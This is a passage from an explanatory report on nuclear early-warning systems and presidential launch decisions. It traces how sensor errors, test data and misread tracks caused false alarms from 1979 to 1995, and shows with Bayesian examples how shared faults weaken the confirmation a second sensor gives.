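# Human judgement and procedure in nuclear launch decisions when sensor information is corrupted

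## How a missile warning reaches the person who can order a launch

A nuclear early-warning system is a network of satellites, radars, computers and crews that detects missile launches and reports them to national leaders. The United States and the Soviet Union built the first ones during the Cold War, when each feared that a surprise attack could destroy its nuclear forces on the ground. Early warning lets a leader fire back while the attacking missiles are still in the air. It also creates the danger that a leader might fire back at an attack that is not happening. Both countries' systems have produced false alarms.

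The American system is the best documented. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) traces it to a chain of fifty-seven radar stations around the Arctic Circle, which the United States and Canada completed in 1957 to watch for Soviet bombers. By that year the Soviet Union had an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a land-based rocket that could reach the continental United States in under thirty minutes, and the Arctic radars could not detect it. In 1961 the US Air Force finished a set of radars built to detect missiles, and it added satellites in the 1970s. Newer versions of both are in service today.

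### What the satellites and radars detect

Infrared satellites detect a large rocket by its exhaust plume, which is very hot for the first few minutes of flight, known as the boost phase. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a US Navy lieutenant's master's thesis, models the warning system step by step. It describes a missile that accelerates from rest to about 7 kilometres a second over several hundred seconds and climbs to about 200 kilometres before its main engines stop. A small vehicle with a much weaker exhaust then releases the warheads, which coast for roughly 1,000 seconds, rising to about 1,000 kilometres before they descend. The satellites therefore detect a launch well but most of the later flight badly. In Marsh's model, a quick report flags a possible launch within 30 seconds, and a fuller report with the probable launch point and direction follows a minute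 and a half later.

Ground radars detect objects whether they are hot or cold. A radar sends out radio pulses and measures the echoes to find an object's position and speed. A computer can then work out where the object came from and where and when it will land. Detection of a distant missile is delayed because the missile must first climb high enough to come into the radar's view. Knight-Boyle lists five main radar sites, in Greenland, the United Kingdom, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, in *All the King's Weapons*, a 2025 study for the Federation of American Scientists. The radars have a range of about 3,000 miles and could detect an ICBM roughly ten minutes after launch, depending on where it was launched.

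Checking one kind of sensor against the other is called dual phenomenology. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) defines it as a process that uses "two independent information sources using different physical principles". Sunlight reflecting off the Earth may look like a rocket plume to an infrared sensor, but it produces no radar echo travelling along a missile's path. An old rocket body falling out of orbit produces an echo but no plume. Agreement between two satellites is weaker evidence, because the same reflection can trigger both.

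Published accounts differ on how binding this check is. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, describe it as a US requirement that two sources confirm an incoming missile before any retaliatory launch. That seems too strong, since Knight-Boyle writes that a president under severe time pressure may decide to launch before the ground radars have added any information. On the available evidence, dual phenomenology affects what the warning crews report and how confident they are in it, but does not limit what the president may order.

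### How the data reach the command posts

The fullest official description of the data's route is more than forty years old. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, reported to the Senate Armed Services Committee after two false alarms in June of that year. The two senators described four command posts:

- the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, a joint command with Canada whose job was to judge whether an attack was under way;
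- the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles;
- the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon;
- an alternate to the Pentagon centre, at Fort Ritchie in Maryland.

The satellites and coastal radars, which were meant to detect missiles launched from submarines, sent their data directly to all four posts. These missiles can leave the least time to react. Every other radar reported only to NORAD, which analysed the data and passed on its results. In a submarine attack, duty officers at the other three posts could therefore compare a display of the direct sensor data with one based on NORAD's calculations, but they had only NORAD's analysis of anything the remaining radars detected.

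The present arrangement is broadly similar. Ground stations process the satellite data and send the results at once to NORAD, the Pentagon centre and Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which took over the nuclear role of the Strategic Air Command. The current satellites, which the military began deploying in 2011, are due for replacement.

### The three assessment conferences

A sensor reading does not go directly to the president. In the system Hart and Goldwater described, any sign of a real threat, or even ambiguous data, set off a formal conference call among the command posts, and the call could rise through three levels.

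A *missile display conference* joined the duty officers at the four posts. According to Marsh, any of them could call one to decide whether a reading came from a threatening missile. NORAD's operators would call the ground stations to ask whether it also appeared on the screens there. Most conferences were routine, and the crews held more than a thousand in 1979 alone. A conference ended when NORAD's commander judged that all the available data indicated either a threat or no threat.

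If the commander thought a threat possible, the next step was a *threat assessment conference*, which brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking military officer. They tried to establish what kind of threat it was and could order early steps to protect the forces, such as getting bombers ready to take off. In Marsh's account, the commander also graded the assessment, rating it "high confidence" if more than one family of sensors had confirmed the threat.

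A *missile attack conference* brought in all the senior officials, including the president. Nobody had convened one when Hart and Goldwater reported in 1980 or when Marsh finished the thesis in 1985.

Under this design, the president hears of a warning only after two groups of people have failed to dismiss it. Marsh pointed out that assembling each call takes time, during which any missiles would keep approaching.

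More recent accounts use other names for the calls. Knight-Boyle interviewed Robert Kehler, a retired general who once led STRATCOM, and Greg Weaver, a former official on the Joint Chiefs' staff. Kehler described "a graduated set of activities that occur from the bottom up", in which advisers first try to confirm the warning against any intelligence they have. More senior people then join the call, known as an emergency conference, including the president if necessary. Once the president wants to discuss nuclear options, the Pentagon centre opens a separate nuclear decision conference, in which the president can choose a strike and the staff can authenticate the order.

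The sequence Kehler describes has an exception. If the warning looked like a massive surprise attack, the STRATCOM commander or the officer in charge at the Pentagon centre would probably bring in the president immediately. This makes sense if the attack is real, because time is short. But it also means that a false alarm resembling an all-out attack would reach the president faster, and after less checking, than one resembling a single stray missile.

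### The timetable

The most detailed public timetable is an unofficial reconstruction by Bruce Blair, a former Air Force missile launch officer. Global Zero, a group he co-founded that campaigns for the elimination of nuclear weapons, published it. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) assumes a Russian missile attack and a president who chooses to fire back before the missiles land.

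| Minutes after Russian launch | Events in Blair's reconstruction |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the rocket plumes and transmit the data to the command posts |
| 4 | Crews at NORAD and STRATCOM report their confidence in the threat (none, medium or high) and brief their commanders |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff notify the president and dial in whichever advisers they can reach |
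| 9–10 | The STRATCOM commander briefs the president on the threat, the response options and their consequences, and recommends one |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight; crews confirm the attack and computers update the predicted targets |
| 10–17 | The president receives updates, deliberates and may consult others |
| 17–17.5 | The president states a choice, and the Pentagon centre checks the president's identity by code |
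| 18–20 | The Pentagon centre sends out the launch order |
| 20–22 | Launch crews authenticate the order, unlock the missiles and send the launch signals |
| 22–27 | US land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode on the United States |
| 35–40 | US submarines begin to launch |
| 50–60 | US missile warheads reach Russia |

The president gets the first briefing at around minute ten, just before the radars begin to detect anything, so the case for believing in the attack rests at that point on the satellites and any available intelligence. Any radar evidence arrives while the president is already deliberating. The crews in Blair's account can also report high confidence at minute four, before any northern radar could have detected an ICBM, whereas Marsh reserved that grade for a warning that two types of sensor had confirmed. Perhaps the practice changed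 between 1985 and 2019, or perhaps the early grade is only provisional, but the published record does not settle the question.

In Blair's account, the president has about seven minutes between the briefing and the order. A Congressional Research Service paper on launch authority reports that some analysts put the figure at less than ten. These estimates should not all count as independent confirmation, because writers in this field borrow from one another. Knight-Boyle, for example, takes several timings from Blair.

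Marsh's model leaves about 22 minutes between the second sensor's detection of an ICBM and the last moment for deciding on a response, far more than Blair's estimate. Most of the gap comes from what each author counts. Marsh puts the second detection as early as five or six minutes into the flight and the last moment for a decision three minutes before impact. Blair assumes the radars report later and allows about ten minutes after the president's choice to send the order, authenticate it and get all the missiles out of their silos. Marsh's 22 minutes also have to cover the conferences, and both accounts leave the president much less time than that to think.

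Missiles launched from submarines leave less time to respond. The Congressional Research Service puts their flight time at perhaps half that of an ICBM, or about 15 minutes, if the submarine is close to the American coast. In Blair's timetable, the president has not yet given an order by then. Marsh's model leaves four minutes between the second detection and the last moment for a decision. Hart and Goldwater added that these missiles could destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts, so the warning system might work as designed only briefly.

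According to Blair's notes, as many as a dozen senior officials and commanders are supposed to join the president's emergency conference, but some have failed to join in time, both in exercises and in real events. Those who do join just listen unless the president asks for their views. The STRATCOM commander always presents the strike options and has, over time, taken a larger part in assessing the warning too. Hart and Goldwater had advised against combining such roles. They wanted one command to judge whether the country was under attack and another to manage the response, arguing that the two jobs required different considerations and would both have to be done at a moment of enormous pressure. Everyone they consulted agreed, although the senators admitted that hardly anyone had formally studied the question.

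### Who decides, and what the choices are

In the United States, only the president can decide to launch nuclear weapons, a power known as sole authority. Knight-Boyle dates the written policy to 1948, when the National Security Council adopted a paper leaving the use of atomic weapons to the "Chief Executive". The Defense Department restated the policy in 2024. The president may ask for advice but does not need anyone's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. General Mark Milley, as Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the chain of command.

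Military personnel have a duty to obey only legal orders. The Congressional Research Service expects that doubts about legality would more often lead to consultation, and perhaps a changed order, than to a refusal. The code on the card the president carries proves that the caller is the president, but not that the warning is sound. Some members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's sole authority to order a launch, but none is in force.

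Sole authority includes the authority to do nothing. A president who believes a warning can respond in two broad ways.

*Launch on warning* means launching after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has exploded. US texts often call it launch under attack, though Marsh treated the two phrases as names for different policies and found that other writers defined them in conflicting ways or used them interchangeably. The deadline for deciding comes mainly from the land-based missiles, which sit in fixed silos that an attacker can target. A president who waits may lose many of them. Bomber crews can take off on a warning and turn back if it proves false, but nobody can recall a missile after launch.

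*Riding out an attack* means absorbing the strike and deciding on retaliation afterwards. This removes the risk of responding to a false alarm, because explosions would already have confirmed the attack, but the country would suffer the full force of a real attack before responding. It is practical because some forces would probably survive, especially submarines at sea.

Current US policy allows a president either to launch when sensors report incoming weapons or to wait. Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* stresses that nothing requires a launch in response to such a report, and that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that US forces could withstand a first strike without relying on launch under attack. The missiles still stay ready to fire within minutes. The policy could change. According to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026),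 the Defense Department decided this year to carry out a "nuclear strategy review" instead of the formal posture review that earlier administrations conducted.

### Other nuclear-armed states

Much less is public about the other countries. Russia's system is the closest to the American one. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes both as vast Cold War networks that link hundreds of sites, satellites and aircraft under a single decision-maker. Russia's published nuclear policy allows the country to use nuclear weapons if it has reliable data about a ballistic missile launch against it, which amounts to keeping launch on warning available.

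China is moving in that direction from a very different starting point. The US Defense Department assessed in 2025 that China now has the large radars and infrared satellites to support a counterstrike before an enemy's first warheads explode. Richter and Tom looked for signs of an American-style cross-check in Chinese military and technical writing and concluded that China probably has no such firm rule. Chinese researchers seem more interested in combining the readings of many sensors into one quick assessment, which can make it hard to tell afterwards which sensor detected what. Richter and Tom concede that outsiders cannot be very sure. For now, China probably could not launch most of its missiles within minutes of a warning, because it appears to store their warheads separately. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that China has about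 620 warheads and think it keeps nearly all of them apart from their launchers, although a few land-based missiles may carry warheads during exercises.

Britain and France have smaller forces and no missiles in silos. Britain puts all its own warheads on submarines, and France divides its warheads between submarines and aircraft. The prime minister authorises use in Britain, and the president does in France. Each country keeps a submarine hidden at sea, so neither leader has the American president's reason to hurry, which is that silo-based missiles may be destroyed within twenty minutes.

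That time pressure is greatest about ten minutes into Blair's timetable. The president has heard a commander's assessment and recommendation and has about seven minutes left to decide how to respond. The radars may not have confirmed anything yet, and the warning may be false.

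## How sensor information becomes corrupted

An error can enter a missile warning at any point between the sensors and the president. Corrupted sensor information is warning information that misleads because someone misread a signal, the data were false, altered or missing, or people gave a true signal the wrong meaning. Sorting cases by where the error entered is useful because a check that catches one error may not catch another. For example, a second radar might show that an object reported as a missile by the first is space debris, but it will not show that a real rocket is carrying scientific instruments.

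Corruption can produce a false alarm or hide a real attack. Almost all recorded cases are false alarms, which is unsurprising because no country has yet launched a nuclear missile attack.

### A real object misread: Mount Hebo, 3 October 1979

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon command centre telephoned Colonel William Odom and put him into a threat assessment conference. Odom was military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. One of three radars on the West Coast had indicated a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom (1979) told Brzezinski in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that it was chilling to hear NORAD repeat that it had "high confidence in the system" and to wonder how to use the four or five minutes left.

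According to Odom, the duty officer at the Pentagon should technically have opened a wider emergency call that included Brzezinski, Defense Secretary Harold Brown and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officer considered doing so but decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

The radar, at Mount Hebo in Oregon, had picked up an old rocket body, not a missile. The rocket body was in a low orbit, close to falling back to Earth, and according to Hart and Goldwater, this generated a false report of both a launch and an impact. The details became public much later, when the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records, released Odom's memo with *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

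Odom mentioned that another radar had reported a track with "high confidence" a few weeks earlier. That track was accurate, but the object was again a piece of space debris. "High confidence" seems to have meant that the equipment was working and had detected an object, not that the object was a missile.

Warning systems can mistake natural signals for missiles. In 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, which led to a report of a missile attack. In 1983 Soviet satellites apparently mistook sunlight for rocket plumes, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false. AI software that classifies sensor readings could also misidentify objects.

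Hart and Goldwater explained that the satellites' computers compare each infrared signal with those of earlier Soviet missiles, and that various things in the atmosphere and on the ground produce similar signals. A less sensitive system would raise fewer false alarms but might miss a launch, so the crews have to sort through many doubtful readings. They held 78 missile display conferences in 1979 over detections that might have threatened North America, and another 69 in the first half of 1980.

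Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), thought that errors like Mount Hebo's could happen again because no system can cover every exception. But its *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) treats the failure at NORAD five weeks after Mount Hebo's as preventable.

### False data in the system: NORAD, 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet missile attack, though no sensor had detected one. Simulated attack data had got into the live warning computers, which automatically sent the warning on to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain.

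Brown explained the incident to Carter in a top-secret memo, which Odom forwarded to Brzezinski (*NORAD False Alarm*, 1979). The NORAD staff could not tell at first that the attack was simulated, so they began alerting and checking procedures for a mass raid. An officer at the Pentagon centre called a threat assessment conference. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president could direct a nuclear war, although neither the president nor the defense secretary was on board (National Security Archive, *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, 2012).

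Meanwhile, officers at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon had noticed anomalies in the warning within a minute, because they also received data directly from some of the sensors. NORAD's own staff noticed them at about the same time. Their display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on the way, but the radars had detected no missiles and the satellites had detected no launches, though both were working normally. Brown wrote that the conference conclusively judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm.

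Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, points out that the warning appeared at all four command posts, so it did not look like a local glitch. All four were displaying copies of the same false data. This is an example of a common cause, a single fault or deception that makes several supposedly independent sources wrong together. The satellites' and radars' own readings were still useful to the officers because the fault had not affected them.

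Early press reports blamed the false warning on a staff member who had loaded the wrong training tape, and Wright repeats that version. The National Security Archive calls it a distortion. It says NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow moved to the regular warning display. A short U.S. Space Force history also describes a planned software test, which was supposed to run on an off-line backup system.

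The test-software account is better supported, but nobody has explained its last step. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that the precise failure could not be reproduced and might have been human error, computer error or both. NORAD officials had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but their superiors refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, the government spent $16 million on a separate test facility.

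In a later posting, the National Security Archive reports that the screens showed 1,400 missiles. This need not conflict with Brown's figure of more than 200, because Brown counted only submarine-launched missiles.

The timings are harder to reconcile. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that the test data ran for three minutes and that NORAD took eight minutes to assess that no attack was under way, while Brown puts it at under six. Perhaps the conference reached its conclusion before NORAD issued a formal assessment, but neither account gives enough detail to tell. The difference matters because the president's briefing begins at about minute nine in Blair's timetable.

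Accounts differ on what the nuclear forces did. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that nobody ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. Wright writes that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, says the bomber and missile forces were on "full alert".

Brown's account is probably the best of these, because it dates from the same month and Brown had access to the people involved. Bomber crews did start their engines in June 1980, when a faulty chip produced more false warnings, and later writers may have merged the incidents. Some evidence supports Wright, though. Hart and Goldwater found that, until after the June alarms, the Strategic Air Command's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber crews on any indication of an attack. If those instructions already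 applied in November, it would be odd for the officer to have done nothing.

Brown found the episode reassuring overall because the staff had used their judgement and the design had let them override the computers. The GAO was less reassured, and told Congress in 1985 that during the false warnings of this period American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both could be right, because people can stop an error after coming too close to acting on it.

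The alarm also worried Moscow. In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom dismissed a complaint from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, as the start of a propaganda campaign. Marshall Shulman, an adviser on Soviet policy, disagreed in a 1979 memo for the State Department. He asked whether Americans would not be concerned if a similar Soviet alarm sent a dozen planes into the air. He added that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them was disturbing. Because the American planes really were in the air, Soviet observers could have detected them correctly and still drawn the wrong conclusion about American intentions.

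### The phone call to Brzezinski

The best-known story about the November alarm may be about a different night. Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later became defense secretary, retold Brzezinski's account in a 1996 memoir. In that account, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski decided to wait for confirmation before calling Carter. Odom called again and said the number was 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems had detected no launches.

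Gates attributed the alarm to exercise tapes, which fits November 1979, and the National Security Archive accepted that date in 2012. Kimball dates the call to 3 June 1980 instead, and several details support this:

- The June alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington and lasted roughly half an hour, which fits a call at three in the morning.
- The display at the Strategic Air Command that night showed 200 missiles and then another 2,020, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter. Together these come close to Gates's 2,200.
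- Odom listened to the June conference and called it "eerie", in a remark that the National Security Archive has since published.

None of this proves that Odom woke Brzezinski that night. A National Security Archive document lists whom White House staff should notify, and for a threat assessment conference it lists only a duty officer. The national security adviser is to be notified when a missile attack conference is convened, and nobody convened one in either alarm. Odom could still have telephoned on his own initiative, and Brzezinski's memory of being woken may well be accurate. But the story is poor evidence that Carter was a minute away from a warning call in November 1979, because it came second-hand, many years later, and seems to combine two incidents.

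### A true track with the wrong meaning: Norway, 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage research rocket from Norway's northern coast to study the northern lights. The rocket climbed to 1,453 kilometres, according to EUCOM, the US military command for Europe. Russian officers at the Olenegorsk radar station detected what looked like a four-stage missile. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022) explains that the rocket's altitude and distance closely resembled those of a Trident II, a missile that American submarines carry.

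The radar correctly detected a large rocket in flight, so the error came afterwards, when people had to work out what the rocket was for. Comparing two kinds of sensor would not necessarily have helped, because a research rocket has a hot exhaust and a radar echo just as a missile does. Norway's foreign ministry had announced the launch a month earlier, but the crew did not know this, and no sensor could supply the information they needed.

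The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin and the briefcase a Russian president would use to order a nuclear launch. People still disagree about how dangerous this was. The BBC's *Somebody perhaps decided to test us* (2026) quotes Peter Pry, a former CIA official, who called it the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age because no leader had ever before opened such a briefcase in response to what seemed a real threat, when an immediate launch was possible.

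Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) gives reasons to doubt the more alarming accounts. A former Russian diplomat confirmed that the alert reached the briefcase, but several sources, including the diplomat, indicate that officials in Moscow quickly recognised the mistake and stood down. Pavel Podvig, a researcher on Russian nuclear forces, is also sceptical of the more alarming accounts.

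Much of this disagreement is about what counts as close. If the accounts of the briefcase are right, Yeltsin had the means to order a launch and was nearer to the point of decision than Carter was in 1979. But these accounts do not show that anyone recommended a launch or that Yeltsin seriously considered one, so Pry's claim seems too strong. The incident is still serious, because a misunderstanding about a single scientific rocket reached the president.

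The Americans had misjudged an accurate track, less seriously, in March 1980, when a Soviet submarine exercise near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, included real missile launches. Early in a flight, a computer can only estimate a range of places where a missile might land, known as a threat fan. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that one missile's fan included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, once further tracking had shown the staff that the missiles were landing in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. In 1995, more tracking would eventually have shown where the rocket was going, but knowing about Norway's announcement would have made this clear from the start.

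### Sensors that go blind

Information can also mislead because part of it is missing. In May 2024, Ukrainian drones attacked two Russian early-warning radar stations, at Armavir in the south and near Orsk, close to Kazakhstan. Satellite photographs showed damage at Armavir, while the effect at Orsk was less clear. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and was fighting a conventional war in which the radars could be military targets, but they are also part of Russia's system for detecting a nuclear attack.

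Losing a radar makes other errors harder to catch, though it does not usually cause a false alarm directly. If a satellite then reports a launch in the direction the radar used to cover, the crews have no radar track to compare it with. If a real missile comes from that direction, they may detect it later, or only when another radar picks it up.

A warning radar that suddenly stops transmitting may have broken down or been hit in a conventional strike. The loss could also be the start of a nuclear attack, since an attacker planning one might well destroy warning radars first. Russia's published nuclear policy adds to the danger because it lists attacks on facilities needed for a nuclear response among the conditions that could justify using nuclear weapons.

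During the November 1979 alarm, the empty satellite and radar displays were strong evidence against an attack because the staff knew those sensors were working. An empty display from a broken sensor would not have been evidence either way. Crews therefore have to know the condition of each sensor as well as its reading.

### Deliberate deception

Nobody set out to deceive the warning system in any of these cases, but analysts worry that somebody might. The European Leadership Network's *A Guardrails and Self-Assessment (GSA) Framework for Emerging and Disruptive Technologies*, a set of recommendations for nuclear-armed governments, lists cyber-attacks on early-warning and decision-support systems among the risks. It also warns that officials may struggle to identify an attacker, especially if a third party is imitating someone else, and that military staff may ignore signs of an intrusion.

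The main reason to treat deception separately is that accidental errors are often easy to recognise. In June 1980, a faulty chip put random numbers on the displays, and different command posts received different numbers, so the crews soon stopped believing them. A deceiver would have good reason to make the false information consistent. Agreement between sources would then be weaker evidence than usual that the information was correct, because the same person might have corrupted all of them. A deceiver might also want to hide a real attack, or to start a war between two other countries.

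Deception could do harm even after the staff discovered it, because a crew that knows an intruder has altered one display may also doubt the accurate ones. The European Leadership Network recommends regular testing for weaknesses, backup systems, and exercises in which operators practise recognising an intrusion. These precautions are sensible, but the framework is based on what is possible and does not document an actual deception, so it gives little basis for estimating how likely one is.

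### Attacks the system could miss

In June 1980, after three false warnings in two weeks, Brown told Carter that repeated false alarms must not cause the staff to ignore a real one. If false alarms make crews much more sceptical, a warning system can fail even when its sensors and computers work perfectly. The sensors detect the missiles and the screens show them correctly, but the people on duty decide that the computer has malfunctioned again.

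The crews in June quickly recognised the false data, but there was some confusion while they searched for the source. Senators Hart and Goldwater asked whether the same crews could have dealt with a harder case, in which stray data came before a real attack, either by coincidence or because an attacker had arranged it. Either way, the staff would be wrong to stop looking after correctly identifying some of the data as false.

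A country that fails to detect an attack at first may still be able to retaliate with submarines, but a country that launches because of a false alarm has started a nuclear war. That is a good reason to demand strong evidence before launching. Weaker evidence can still justify moving bomber crews or checking the radars, since those steps do little harm if the warning turns out to be false.

### Knowing, suspecting and having no idea

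What a decision-maker should do about corrupted information depends a great deal on whether they know about it.

Someone who knows which information is corrupted can set it aside. On 6 March 1980, during a test of the satellite warning system, an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position and sent out test data as though they were real. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) reports that everyone concerned realised immediately what had happened, because the organisers had told all the users about the test 72 hours in advance, warning lights were on, and they were all on an open telephone line. NORAD still held a missile display conference, as its procedures required, but no forces reacted.

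Discarding corrupted data does not show that there is no attack. A simulated missile on a screen is no evidence about whether a real one is in the air, so the decision-maker has to turn to sources that are still reliable. If there are none, they do not know whether an attack is under way and should not assume that there isn't one. They also need to identify the corrupted data correctly, or they may discard a true warning.

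Someone who suspects corruption cannot safely discard the warning or rely on it. The duty officer faced this problem on the night of the Mount Hebo alarm, when one radar reported a missile and no second radar confirmed it. The best response is to look for evidence that the suspected fault could not have affected, and meanwhile to take only protective steps that can be reversed. Looking for this evidence takes time, and there may be very little of it if the missile is real.

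Passing the warning to someone more senior, even the president, does not necessarily help, because that person may see only the same unconfirmed track. Odom told Brzezinski that the staff could have put both him and Carter on the line at once that night, but that the data were too uncertain for anyone to decide with confidence.

**Someone who has no idea** that the information is corrupted cannot respond to the corruption. NORAD's staff were in this position for the first minute or so of the November alarm, as were the Russian radar crew when they detected the Norwegian rocket. Telling such people to ignore false data is useless because the data look true to them. Other people have to protect them in advance by giving them independent sensors, making sure launch notices reach them, and requiring them to check even warnings that seem convincing.

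People can move quickly from being unaware that information is corrupted to suspecting it, and then to being sure. On 9 November, NORAD staff became suspicious in about a minute and were sure within six or eight. They could do so because they had working sensors to compare with the false display. A leader who received only a summary of that display would have had much less reason to become suspicious.

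## How much a warning should change the belief that an attack is under way

The crews who handled the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 had to decide how far to believe each warning. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for this kind of problem, how strongly someone should believe in an attack after a warning depends on how likely they thought an attack was beforehand, and on how much more likely the warning would be during an attack than without one.

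People easily overlook how likely they thought an attack was before the warning. If attacks are rarer than false alarms, most alarms will be false, even from a system that detects every attack and rarely raises a false alarm.

The rule is simplest in terms of odds. Odds of 1 to 4 mean one chance in favour for every four against, which is a probability of 20%. In this form, Bayes' rule is a multiplication:

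odds of attack after the report = odds of attack before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting the warning if an attack is under way, divided by the probability of getting it if there is no attack. A ratio of 100 turns odds of 1 to 10,000 into odds of 1 to 100, so the probability of an attack is still only about 1%.

### How often the alarms were false

Using the rule requires knowing how often alarms occur without an attack. The best public figures come from Hart and Goldwater. From January 1979 to June 1980, American crews held 147 missile display conferences over detections that might have threatened North America, in addition to 3,703 routine ones. They also held four threat assessment conferences, which are at a more senior level. None of the detections was an attack. Four high-level alarms in 18 months is about 2.67 a year.

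That rate depends heavily on the period. All four conferences took place in the eight months from October 1979 to June 1980. Marsh obtained NORAD's figures for the seven years from 1977 to 1983, which include six threat assessment conferences, or about 0.9 a year, and none after 1980. Over the same period, missile display conferences on possible threats rose from 43 to 255 a year. Marsh attributed the rise to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference, so the counts partly reflect how crews decided to call conferences.

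The conferences also differed in how alarming they were. On 3 June 1980, all the command posts already believed that the data were wrong when the Pentagon duty officer called the threat assessment conference. The officer called it to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. NORAD's spokesmen thought that a computer or a communications link sent out false information two or three times a year, but nobody kept records of these errors before June 1980.

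### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are illustrative, except for the rate of 2.67 false high-level alarms a year. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack is 1% a year and a real attack would always set off an alarm. Over a hundred years, one would expect one real attack and 267 false alarms. The probability that any given alarm means an attack is therefore 1 in 268, or about 0.4%.

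Now suppose that a crisis raises the chance of attack to 1% *a day*. Over a hundred such days, we would expect one real attack and about 0.73 false alarms. The probability that an alarm from the same sensors is real is now about 58%.

The answers differ so much because the odds of an attack before the alarm differ. The chance of a false alarm on any one day is about 1 in 137, so an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack that day by about 137 in both cases. In peacetime, it raises the chance of an attack from about 1 in 36,500 to 1 in 267. In the crisis, it raises the odds from 1:99 to about 1.4:1.

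A second sensor can help a great deal. Suppose it always confirms a real attack and wrongly confirms one false alarm in 100. Its confirmation multiplies the odds of an attack by another 100, which raises the probability to about 27% in peacetime and 99% in the crisis.

This assumes that the two sensors err independently. Suppose instead that 10% of false alarms have a common cause that makes both sensors' reports false, such as test data in a computer that both reports pass through. In the other 90%, the second sensor still wrongly confirms the attack one time in 100. It therefore confirms 10.9% of all false alarms, so its confirmation multiplies the odds of an attack by only about nine. The probability of an attack is then about 3% in peacetime and 93% in the crisis.

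| Evidence | Peacetime | Crisis | Crisis with ten times as many false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm from one sensor | 0.4% | 58% | 12% |
| Second sensor confirms, independent errors | 27% | 99% | 93% |
| Second sensor confirms, common cause in 10% of false alarms | 3% | 93% | 56% |

A better second sensor would hardly change the bottom row. Even if it made no errors of its own, the common cause would still make it confirm a tenth of false alarms, so its confirmation could not multiply the odds of an attack by more than ten. Adding a third or fourth sensor with the same weakness would not raise that limit, so finding and removing the common cause would help more.

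The probabilities in the example also depend on the rate of false alarms. With Marsh's longer record of six false alarms in seven years, the probability of an attack after a single alarm would be about 1% in peacetime and 81% in the crisis.

### Why independence matters so much

Marsh estimated how often two kinds of sensor would give false alarms at the same time if their errors were independent. The calculation assumes one false alarm a year, arriving at random, and counts a coincidence when a second arrives within 27 minutes of the first, so that the two overlap for at least the three minutes needed to launch. Since a year has 525,600 minutes, the chance is about 0.00005 for each alarm, or about one coincidence in 19,467 years. For submarine-launched missiles, which allow only nine minutes, Marsh's figure is 58,400 years.

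Marsh concluded that the United States would probably never launch by accident if it insisted on confirmation by both kinds of sensor. But the very long waiting times behind this conclusion depend on the assumption that false alarms in one kind of sensor are unrelated to those in the other. If one in ten false alarms had a cause that affected both kinds, a double false alarm would happen about once every ten years. Marsh acknowledged that sabotage would raise the risk, but did not include ordinary shared faults in the calculation.

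Others have been more cautious. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NC3 Is There a Ghost in the Machine* (2018) summarises a 1987 analysis by Ashton Carter, later defense secretary. Carter thought redundant sensors were very unlikely to give false reports at the same time unless they could fail in the same way, in which case the system might defeat itself. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) applies the same warning to dual phenomenology. Unless analysts fully understand the sources of uncertainty, two reports that seem independent may share an error, as the displays at four command posts did in November 1979.

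### What a crisis does to the false-alarm rate

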